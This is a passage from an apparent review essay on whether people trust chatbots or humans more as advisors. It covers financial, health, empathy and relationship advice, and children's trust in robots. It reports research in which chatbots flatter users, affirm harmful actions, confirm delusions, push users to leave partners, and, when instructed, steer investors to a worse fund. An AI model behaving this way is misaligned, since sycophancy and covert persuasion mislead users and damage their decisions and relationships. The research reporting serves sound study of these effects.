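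In surveys like these, people can ask for a doctor without giving anything up. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, instead had 3,000 American adults weigh a clinician's presence against other things they might want. Participants imagined visiting a clinic with a rash, which an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each compared six pairs of visits that varied randomly in the AI's accuracy, its training data, who had approved it and whether a clinician was present.

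A clinician's presence raised the chance of choosing a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Improving the AI's accuracy from worse than a general practitioner's to about the same had a similar effect, at 19.1 points, and making it better than a specialist's added 32.5. Bracic says in Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now* that such a study shows what patients choose, not just what they say is important in the abstract. However, the visits were imaginary and all of them used AI. The clinician was there in addition to the AI and never contradicted it, so the 18.4 points measure a wish for supervision more than a tendency to believe the doctor over the AI when they disagree.

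In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 American adults rated advice on ten scales. They rated advice written in the style of an expert above advice written in the style of an AI on nine of them, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence that people side with humans than it first seems, because the study compared styles of writing. The researchers kept the facts, figures and recommendation the same and wrote each piece of advice in three styles: neutral and analytical for the AI, structured and principle-based for a certified planner, and informal and personal for an online forum. They varied the label separately, so some participants saw the correct source, some a false one and some none.

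With no label at all, the planner's style still won on eight of the ten scales, so most of its advantage cannot come from an aversion to machines. Correct labels had only one significant effect, making the advice seem to fit the person's situation better by 0.40 standard deviations. Kapadia and colleagues found almost the same gain, 0.42, when they credited the AI-style advice to a planner or a forum. The forum's style earned no more trust than the AI's, so being human was not a general advantage. A chatbot could presumably close much of the gap with the planner by writing like one, although participants only rated short texts and did not have to act on the advice.

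### Choices with something at stake

Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut*, had people play three games for small sums of money so that they had a reason to care about the advice. According to an appendix to an earlier version of the paper (2024), participants could choose advice from someone who had just played or from a chatbot. In the first game, the stag hunt, each of two players could take a guaranteed 50 tokens or try to cooperate. If both tried to cooperate, each got 100 tokens, but a player who tried alone got nothing. In the second game, players could contribute to a shared fund, and in the third, one player decided how to split 100 tokens with another who had no say.

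Babin and Chauhan report that players preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it. Advice from either source made players more cooperative or generous, but human advice had a larger effect. The probability of cooperating in the stag hunt rose by 14%, contributions to the fund by 19% and gifts by 8%.

However, even people who don't dislike machines have a good reason to want a former player's advice in the stag hunt. The best move depends on what the other player will do, and someone who has just played is an example of the kind of person they face. The humans' advice was also more specific and appealed more to social norms, while the chatbot's focused on risk and strategy, so players may have responded to the content of the advice as well as its source.

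The preference for human advice also depends on what the human offers. In the live donation chats that Maier and colleagues studied, people found the chatbot more trustworthy than the human advisors. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the advisors, and gave reasons for its recommendations much more often. Users who have just read a chatbot's full explanation may be less persuaded by a short reply from a person they don't know.

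*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) shows a similar split between the source people choose and the source whose work they rate higher. In the first three of its four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked one of two decks, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and got a caring reply that really came from that source. In the fourth, people described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

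| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and selected online writers | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 148 adults online, on their own experiences | Other people online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

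The ratings are on a seven-point scale. The first row shows the overall quality of the replies, and the others show how comforted, cared for and validated people felt. In every study, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher.

Participants rated only the replies they had asked for, and someone who had just picked the AI may have been more inclined to like what it wrote. This probably doesn't explain the AI's whole lead. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 outsiders to compare replies to other people's experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than even those of crisis responders, and the AI kept its lead over human writers when the evaluators knew who wrote each reply. But the human writers in all these studies were strangers to the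 people they were consoling, and a friend might have done better.

In the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants made 16 or 20 choices in a row and chose the human more often than the AI overall. Yet 97% of them picked the AI at least once, and they preferred its replies and thought more effort had gone into them. This suggests that people don't avoid AI only because they haven't seen how good it is, though the averages don't show whether their preference for the human faded as they read more replies.

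This is perhaps the best recent evidence that people lean toward humans for reasons other than quality. But it concerns comfort, and people who want comfort may care who it comes from. The woman with the prescription wants to know whether two medicines are safe together. She could well prefer a human's sympathy and still believe the chatbot about the cold remedy.

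## The view that people side with the machine

If people lean toward machines, the woman will tend to believe the chatbot about the cold remedy, even without evidence that it knows more than her pharmacist. Logg and colleagues gave the name "algorithm appreciation" to the tendency to rely more on the same advice when it seems to come from a machine than when it seems to come from a person. In 2019 specialists generally expected the opposite. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of one of their experiments, and the average prediction was that people would give the human advice more weight, by 0.14. The participants had given more weight to the algorithm's advice.

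### The same number from two sources

In three of their experiments, Logg and colleagues used averages of earlier participants' guesses as the advice. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, they could truthfully attribute the same number to other people or to an algorithm. The 202 people who guessed a man's weight from a photograph gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 when 215 people forecast songs' positions in the pop chart, and 0.38 and 0.26 when 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date. The dating result is some evidence against the idea that people distrust machines about feelings, although participants were predicting someone else's taste, not their own.

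The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. In another experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. By contrast, 70 American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or other people on questions such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the algorithm's advice.

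None of these participants saw the algorithm make a mistake, so the results are compatible with the earlier finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people lose confidence in a model after watching it err. The results also don't show that people trust algorithms too much. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people either that the advice was one person's guess or that an algorithm had based it on 314 people's guesses. The researchers considered the sensible weights to be 0.5 for the one person and 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, respectively, so they preferred the algorithm but gave its advice too little weight.

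### ChatGPT or a fellow student

Those experiments did little more than label a number as an algorithm's advice, whereas Fu and Hanaki used advice that came from a chatbot. In their study, 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles. Some were written by people, some by GPT-2 (an early language model), and some were begun by a person and finished by the model. The students estimated what share of each article a person had written. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, or from a fellow student, and could revise their own.

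The students gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.592 and their peers' advice 0.326, although the two sources were almost equally accurate. ChatGPT's estimates were off by an average of 27.9 percentage points and the peers' by 28.1. Since the students' own first estimates were about as accurate, a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible for either source. By that standard, they overrated ChatGPT a little and underrated each other by a good deal more. The source affected both whether they moved toward the advice and how far they moved, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues had found an effect mainly on whether people moved.

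The task may have favoured ChatGPT, because people can reasonably expect an AI to be good at recognising AI-written text. Students who thought AI would do better than humans relied on it more, while frequent everyday use of ChatGPT did not have the same effect. This suggests that the students decided whom to rely on by judging competence, as the theory of epistemic vigilance would predict, and that they judged ChatGPT more competent than their classmates.

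In further sessions that Fu and Hanaki ran in 2025, 133 students gave more weight to advice from linguists (0.551) than to advice from ChatGPT (0.505) or from students in earlier sessions (0.322). Fu and Hanaki had predicted that ChatGPT would receive more weight than the linguists. The linguists' estimates were a little less accurate than ChatGPT's, with an average error of about 31 points against 28, although the linguists were not paid for accuracy. The weight on ChatGPT was also lower than in the first sessions, held in 2023 and 2024, perhaps because students had become more doubtful about AI detection. For the woman with the prescription, the linguists are a closer comparison than the students, because a pharmacist has credentials that a classmate lacks.

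### Advisors with something to sell

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested advice on a choice with a right answer and real money at stake. Each investor received 100 tokens in each of six periods and decided how many to put into an index fund. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One charged 2 tokens per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 tokens per purchase and 3%.

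Which fund is better depends on the amount invested. With 50 tokens, the first fund leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 and the second leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7. With 100 tokens, they leave 89.2 and 91.2. Any rise or fall in the index multiplies both figures by the same factor, so the better fund stays better whatever the market does, and caution is no reason to choose the worse one.

The researchers randomly instructed a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to promote one of the funds, without telling investors. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. Some investors instead learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank, which might profit from their choice. Others chatted with a human advisor who earned £2.50 if they chose the promoted fund. These investors knew that the advisor could earn a bonus, but not which choice would trigger it.

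Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who chose it after talking to each advisor.

| Advisor | Advisor promoted the better fund | Advisor promoted the worse fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Lay human advisor | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Professional human advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

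The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It could mislead even people who would have done well alone. Among those who invested at least 67 tokens, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after a chatbot had argued for the wrong fund. Investors didn't seem to mind much, rating their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

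Greubel and colleagues expected the bank's financial interest to make people more suspicious, but it made no detectable difference. The warning was rather vague, and one that named the fund the bank wanted to sell might have worked better. The comparison with professionals is less certain than the one with lay advisors, because only 200 investors talked to someone who reported working as a financial advisor. The chatbots' lead over these professionals was only weakly significant when the advice promoted the better fund, at 6.4 points, and it was smaller when the advice promoted the worse one.

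People may have been responding to the chatbots' arguments rather than trusting them because they were machines. Investors sent about as many messages to the chatbots as to the humans, but the chatbots mentioned fees in 90.8% of conversations and the humans in 80.5%. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate each advisor's persuasiveness without telling it which were human, and it gave the chatbots an average of 6.22 out of 9 and the humans 4.73. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the chatbots' advantage in persuading people to choose the promoted fund from 12.2 points to 2.2, though 6.3 points remained after also adjusting for features of the advisors' language. GPT-5 mini might rate its own style more highly, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a different company's model, produced similar results.

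Much of the chatbots' advantage may therefore have come from making a better case, which a well-prepared person could also do. The experiment cannot settle this, because the advisor's identity and the words of the advice varied together. The results are still strong evidence that a chatbot can have more influence than a person in an ordinary conversation. They are weaker evidence about how people decide when the two disagree, since each investor heard from only one advisor and nobody was there to point out the chatbot's mistake. Investors also chose a fund only once, so they could not become wary after a bad result.

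### Advice about health, work and relationships

People also report acting on chatbots' advice in their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

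Most participants reported following the chatbot's advice, even though the researchers had told them to treat it with caution. More than 60% reported following it when the stakes were high. Giving the chatbot personal details about participants raised the overall share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, so a chatbot that remembers its users might have somewhat more influence. But following the advice did not leave people with better long-term well-being than talking about hobbies.

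Luettgau and colleagues see no sign of algorithm aversion in these results. But nobody in the study received advice from a person, so a friend might have been equally or more influential. The figures are also self-reported, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People also don't adopt everything an AI recommends. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom took an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

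Surveys suggest that trust in chatbots is common, but they provide less evidence about whether people prefer chatbots to humans. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), 38% of 2,000 adults said they trusted language models for advice on personal relationships, and 67% for information about health. In a poll by the price-comparison company Uswitch, *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), 48% of people who had consulted a chatbot about something personal trusted its advice at least as much as that of a friend or relative. This figure combines people who trust both equally with people who prefer the chatbot, so it could be high even if few people side with the machine.

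### Higher ratings without more influence

AI advice often does well when people judge its quality. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked language models' advice on well-being above the most popular advice on the forum Reddit, including for effectiveness and warmth. The best reason to doubt that such ratings lead to influence comes from Maier and colleagues' study of donation chats, in which participants trusted ChatGPT far more than the human advisors but did not donate significantly different amounts.

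Differences in how much people first planned to give don't seem to explain the lack of an effect. Participants who received advice had named a provisional sum before the conversation, and after adjusting for it there was still no difference between ChatGPT and the human advisors. In a further analysis, the donations were about five times as likely if the two kinds of advisor had the same effect as if their effects differed. But each group's average was uncertain by about £4 in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

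Another possible problem is that only 64% of those who chatted with a human believed it was one, although the researchers had promised not to deceive them. If the rest thought they were talking to an AI, the comparison would be less clear. However, donations still did not differ when Maier and colleagues excluded those who had not believed their human advisor was real.

A better explanation is that ChatGPT and the humans suggested similar sums. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly to make the donation decision, it gave the whole £97 prize to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it seems to have adapted to what the user wanted. It never challenged the user's plans outright and affirmed them in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors.

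This may also explain why the chatbots in the fund experiment had so much more effect. They had instructions to promote a particular fund, often not the one the investor would have chosen alone. ChatGPT had no such target in the donation chats, so people could trust it highly and still do roughly what they had planned. A fairer test of its influence would have ChatGPT and the human advisors argue for the same sum, well away from the user's first choice. That might also make the chatbot less popular, since participants found their advisor less manipulative when they felt it agreed with them, whether it was ChatGPT or a person.

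## The view that people side with whoever agrees with them

According to the fourth view, whom the woman with the prescription believes depends on what she was hoping to hear. She will believe the chatbot, which says the cold remedy is safe, if she wants to take it tonight, and the pharmacist if she was already nervous about mixing medicines. Under the views that people side with the human or with the machine, she would favor the same source whatever she hoped to hear.

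On this view, people treat agreement as a sign of goodwill. An informant who agrees seems to be on their side, and one who objects seems to be against them or not to have understood. Even 3-year-olds prefer a benevolent speaker, so people already use goodwill to judge each other, and this view makes it the main cue. Agreement should matter most when a friend or relative objects to something the user has done or wants to do. In a quarrel between sisters, for example, the user can't look up who was right, and the person objecting may be the one the user quarrelled with.

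If people side with whoever agrees with them, an AI would benefit if it agreed with users more than other people do. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an advisor's tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or wants.

Agreement seems to make people surer of themselves. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice assistants for self-diagnosis, cites earlier work in which people's certainty rose more when an AI's advice matched their first judgement. It is less clear that people reject advice that contradicts them. In the experiment on judging ages from photographs, an AI that disagreed swayed even people who had been nearly certain, though they had little stake in a stranger's age.

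### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They used 3,027 general requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 6,560 statements mentioning harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Among replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the person's action, they measured the share that affirmed it. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

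Human replies to the general requests affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, which appears to mean percentage points. The researchers chose only Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate for those posts was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also affirmed 47% of the harmful actions.

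These rates exclude the many replies that took no clear stance. On the general requests, the median model gave only 885 replies with a clear stance. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, explain that they told the models to answer the Reddit posts with only a verdict, so the models could not hedge as they might in conversation.

Maier and colleagues object that the human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. Cheng and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead, but such judgements aren't the same as advice in a conversation. The donation chats provide a fairer comparison, because ChatGPT and the human advisors had similar instructions. ChatGPT still affirmed users nearly twice as often. The gap therefore seems real, although the human advisors were strangers, and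 a friend might be kinder or blunter.

How much a chatbot flatters also depends on the model and the topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude mostly avoided sycophancy when giving guidance. It was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison 2026). These figures come from Anthropic's own automatic classifier, which checked for traits such as a willingness to push back, so they are not comparable with the 51%.

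Someone who knows that an advisor is sycophantic should discount its support. Suppose that a user is as likely to be in the right as in the wrong in a quarrel. A friend sides with 90% of people who are in the right and 20% of people who are in the wrong, while a chatbot sides with 95% and 51%. If they make their errors independently, and the chatbot supports the user while the friend objects, the odds that the user is in the right are:

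(0.95 / 0.51) × (0.10 / 0.80) = 0.23

The person then has about a 19% chance of being right, because the chatbot's support less than doubles the odds, while the friend's objection divides them by eight. An objection from this chatbot would be much stronger evidence than its support, because it rarely objects when people are right.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, in which an AI either affirmed or criticised what someone had done. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a single reply. In the other, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how participants' answers on seven-point scales differed after an affirming reply compared with a critical one.

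| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chats, people whose chatbot had affirmed them were 10% less willing to repair the conflict by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

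People nonetheless thought better of the chatbot that affirmed them. After the live chats, they rated its replies about 9% higher for quality, rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, and gave it 9% more "moral trust". According to the preprint, the moral trust score averages six items, including whether the advisor "has goodwill". The higher score is therefore some evidence that people read agreement as goodwill, although the average doesn't separate goodwill from other qualities such as truthfulness. Participants also often described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair, which suggests that many did not see it as taking their side.

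The experiment that varied the reply's stated source is the most useful for comparing the four views. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote every reply. The human label raised moral trust by 1.09 points, while agreement raised it by 0.68, but the label had no detectable effect on how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to apologise. In quarrels, at least, what the advisor said affected people's judgement more than who seemed to be saying it. However, no participant had an AI take their side while a person objected.

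These experiments also can't separate the effect of support from that of criticism. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and this criticism may have humbled people more than the support emboldened them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues had noticed that people often took neutral replies as support, which might explain why the two versions had similar effects.

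### Chatbots as rivals to friends and family

Ibrahim and colleagues provide better evidence on how a flattering chatbot competes with the people in a user's life. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which an honest friend might well object, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

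People who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the chatbot and to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral chatbot. The effect was small, and feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for 59% of it. Greater certainty did not account for it, so people seem to have become more willing to ask the sycophantic chatbot for advice because it made them feel understood, not necessarily because it convinced them that they were right.

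The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral chatbot's users (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic AI expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

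People often choose a sycophantic chatbot when they can compare it with others. Another 500 participants discussed a personal situation with all three unlabeled versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

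All this concerns whom people ask, not whom they believe after asking both. But the two are related, because a woman who feels she has talked enough about a quarrel may never hear her sister's objection.

### Avoiding other people's judgement

People may also turn to a machine because they are ashamed. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So of MIT and two colleagues at the University of Chicago. In one, 965 people imagined a problem such as a large credit-card debt and chose whether to explain it to a human or an AI. Some read that the debt came from unavoidable medical bills, and others that it came from frivolous spending. Most preferred the human, except when the cause was embarrassing.

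Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent independent experts considered each advisor. People chose the AI if the problem was embarrassing enough, such as someone catching them exaggerating their qualifications, or if the AI seemed skilled enough. In the last experiment, people described an embarrassing money or technology problem of their own. They tried to justify their behaviour to a human 33% of the time and to an AI 15% of the time.

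Zaino adds in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that participants consistently rated human advisors as more competent at solving their problem, so embarrassment can lead people to consult the source they consider less competent. Wanting to avoid embarrassment differs from wanting agreement, because a nonjudgmental advisor can still tell people they are wrong. The effect of perceived competence also supports the idea that people judge an AI much as they judge other people.

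Avoiding judgement in this way could make the chatbot's advice better or worse than a friend's. If people leave out the embarrassing parts when they talk to a friend, the chatbot may know more about the problem, which would be a good reason to give its answer more weight. If the problem is a quarrel, however, the friend may know the other person, while the chatbot usually has only the user's account.

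### Verdicts on partners and relatives

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In one pattern, users described a partner and asked questions such as "am I wrong". Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users mostly accepted these verdicts, and some ended relationships because of them. Some of the people who relied most on Claude dismissed their families or therapists as unhelpful.

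The most common severe problem, Claude confirming delusions or giving people fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of users handing moral judgement over to Claude were rarer. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues did not count separately how often users took Claude's verdict over that of someone close to them. The 8% measures risk, not harm, because a transcript seldom shows whether a partner really was abusive or what the user's friends thought.

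In about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". But in a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Similarly, participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave the affirming chatbot higher ratings.

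Users can also bring an AI's support into an argument with someone else. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), an interview study of young American adults, one man described using a chatbot's agreement before confronting someone. "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident," he said, and he would tell the other person that they could ask it too. But a chatbot can lead a user to consider the other person's side. One man interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said that an AI had pointed out feelings of his parents that he had not considered. This made him more willing to talk to them, and he became closer to his family.

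### When people prefer an advisor who disagrees

The strongest evidence against this view is an experiment in which people most often chose an advisor who recommended against the option their values favoured. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 British and American adults a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. The replies depended on each participant's answers.

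In one dilemma, for example, a person must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For a participant who cared more about other people than about achievement, one advisor recommended the party because going would show care for the friend. Another recommended it because going would strengthen the participant's reputation. The last recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

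Participants most often wanted to ask the advisor that shared their values but recommended the option they did not expect to choose. This advisor received 40% of choices, compared with 31% for the one that matched both their values and their expected decision, and 29% for the one that matched only the decision. This result does not fit a simple version of the view, in which people prefer whoever endorses their expected decision.

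The result is weaker than it seems, however. Two of the three advisors recommended the option that participants were expected to choose, and together these two received 60% of choices. Random choice would have given them 67%, so participants did lean toward the dissenting advisor, but most choices still went to an advisor that agreed with the expected decision. Park and colleagues also inferred the expected decisions from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do. Someone who puts friendship before achievement might still want to stay at home that evening and welcome a kind reason for doing so.

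It is also unclear whether the dissenting advisor attracted participants by expressing their own values or simply by making a different recommendation, because no advisor combined the other option with the other value. Values alone made little difference between the two advisors that recommended the same option.

In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, participants more often chose the sycophantic chatbot. The results may differ because those participants discussed situations from their own lives, whereas participants in the experiment by Park and colleagues read prepared dilemmas. People are probably more open to disagreement when nobody is criticising something they have done.

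The preference for the dissenting advisor also disappeared when participants considered using the same three advisors for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job applicants. Compared with the earlier choices, preference shifted by 12.9 percentage points toward the advisor that matched both their values and their expected decisions, though neither advisor was clearly preferred. When the AI would only be consulted, 12% of participants declined to have an AI advisor at all, and 38% declined when it would act for them.

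A more plausible version of the view is that people favour an informant who seems to understand what they care about, and that agreement is only one sign of this. If so, a sister who objects to a user's plan may keep more influence by arguing from the user's values than from her own priorities. The experiment cannot confirm this because it measured which advisor people would choose to ask, not whether advice changed their decisions.

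Other research suggests that people do sometimes change their minds when an AI disagrees with them. Zaino describes a study by So, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross of a chatbot they designed to challenge mistaken beliefs about money. The chatbot produced a large and lasting shift away from those beliefs, while an ordinary chatbot did about as well as a text box asking people to reflect on why they held them. But people may give up a mistaken belief about money more easily than the belief that they treated their sister fairly.

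## Whether being human counts in itself

Suppose the pharmacist and the chatbot have been right equally often and give equally good reasons. If people prefer humans or machines as such, the woman will still lean one way. If they judge an AI by the same cues they use to judge other people, or side with whoever agrees with them, it should make no difference which one is human. Children provide the clearest tests because researchers can control how often a machine and a person have been right, then have the two contradict each other about an object the child has never seen.

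### Mistakes by robots and by people

Some studies of children use a separate-source design, in which each child sees only one informant. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 in 2017 and 2018. Each child watched a woman or a small humanoid robot, Nao, name familiar objects such as a ball or a book, either correctly or incorrectly. The same informant then named unfamiliar objects, and the researchers recorded whether the child accepted the new names. According to the university's summary, *Robots vs. humans*, the woman matched her movements to the robot's, and someone else asked the questions so that children would not feel pressure to agree with the informant.

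Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. When the informants had made mistakes, children younger than about four and a half accepted more new names from the woman than from the robot, while older children distrusted both about equally. Being human therefore partly offset the loss of trust after mistakes, but only among the younger children.

This protection doesn't seem to be due to something odd about humanoid robots. *Living in a digital ecology* divided 180 Chinese preschoolers among six groups, each with a voice assistant, robot or human that was either accurate or inaccurate. The children were again more lenient toward people than toward machines, and they held mistakes against the voice assistant as well as the robot. Their trust in voice assistants and humans also varied with how much agency they attributed to them, meaning roughly an ability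 to think and act for themselves.

Experience may explain the leniency. A 3-year-old has heard thousands of correct names from adults and perhaps none from a robot, so a robot's few wrong names make up most of what the child knows about robots. If this explanation is right, the child treats being human as evidence of accuracy because adults have usually been right, and forgiving the woman is sensible. The difference should then shrink as children spend more time with machines that are usually right.

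By the time they start school, children can be stricter than adults with both human and robot informants. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played a word game with either a woman or a Nao robot. In each round, the partner suggested one of three names for an unfamiliar object, the player picked a name, and the game showed whether it was right. The partner's first four suggestions were right and the next four were wrong. After each wrong suggestion, some partners admitted a mistake, some admitted it and apologised, and some boasted of having misled the player.

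Older children trusted their partners less than younger children and adults did, and trusted them even less after the errors. Trust fell fastest when the partner had misled the player on purpose. But an apology kept older children's trust for longer when it came from the robot, and not when it came from the woman. The robot repeated its apology as often as the woman did, so repetition alone may not explain why only hers failed. It might still have played a part, since Flanagan and colleagues cite earlier work in which 5- and 6-year-olds were less forgiving of a person who kept giving the same apology for the same offence.

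### When a robot and a person disagree

The woman with the prescription has heard both sources, so experiments in which a robot and a human disagree are closer to her situation. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a human and a robot naming familiar objects. Some children saw both give correct names, some saw only the human do so, and others saw only the robot do so. The two then gave different names to unfamiliar objects, and the children said whom they wanted to ask and which name was correct.

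Children generally sided with whichever informant had been right before. When both had been right, they leaned toward the robot over the human. This is a nearly ideal test of whether being human counts in itself, because the two informants had identical records and contradicted each other.

However, the children may have just liked the robot. They tended to prefer it as a friend and as someone to tell a secret to, neither of which has much to do with knowing the names of things. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, notes that the robot's novelty may have contributed, and that older children leaned more toward the human, especially when the human had been reliable. The children also tended to think that an unreliable human was doing things on purpose, but not that an unreliable robot was. This would give them a reason to hold an error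 against the person more than against the robot, which is the reverse of the leniency Li and Yow found.

*How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?* (Mao, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, extended the object-naming task to include physical science, life science and mathematics. A Nao robot and a human gave conflicting answers to 107 Chinese children aged 4 to 6. The robot had been accurate for one group and the human for the other. The table shows how often children accepted the accurate informant's answer to a new question.

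| Subject | Robot had been accurate | Human had been accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Object names | 87% | 77% |
| Physical science | 75% | 64% |
| Life science | 71% | 67% |
| Mathematics | 73% | 72% |

In every subject, children followed the informant with the better record, whether or not that informant was human. If being human counted in itself, the figures in the right-hand column would be higher than those in the left. They are slightly lower throughout, although gaps of this size between two groups of about 50 children could easily be chance.

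When choosing whom to ask, children in the group where the human had been accurate still picked the robot 51% of the time on physical science and 60% on mathematics. But after hearing both answers, they mostly accepted the human's. They seem to have regarded a robot as the natural thing to ask about numbers, but to have dropped that idea once the two disagreed. Children who were better at working out what people and robots know, believe and feel were less inclined to trust the accurate robot, but there was no such pattern with the accurate human.

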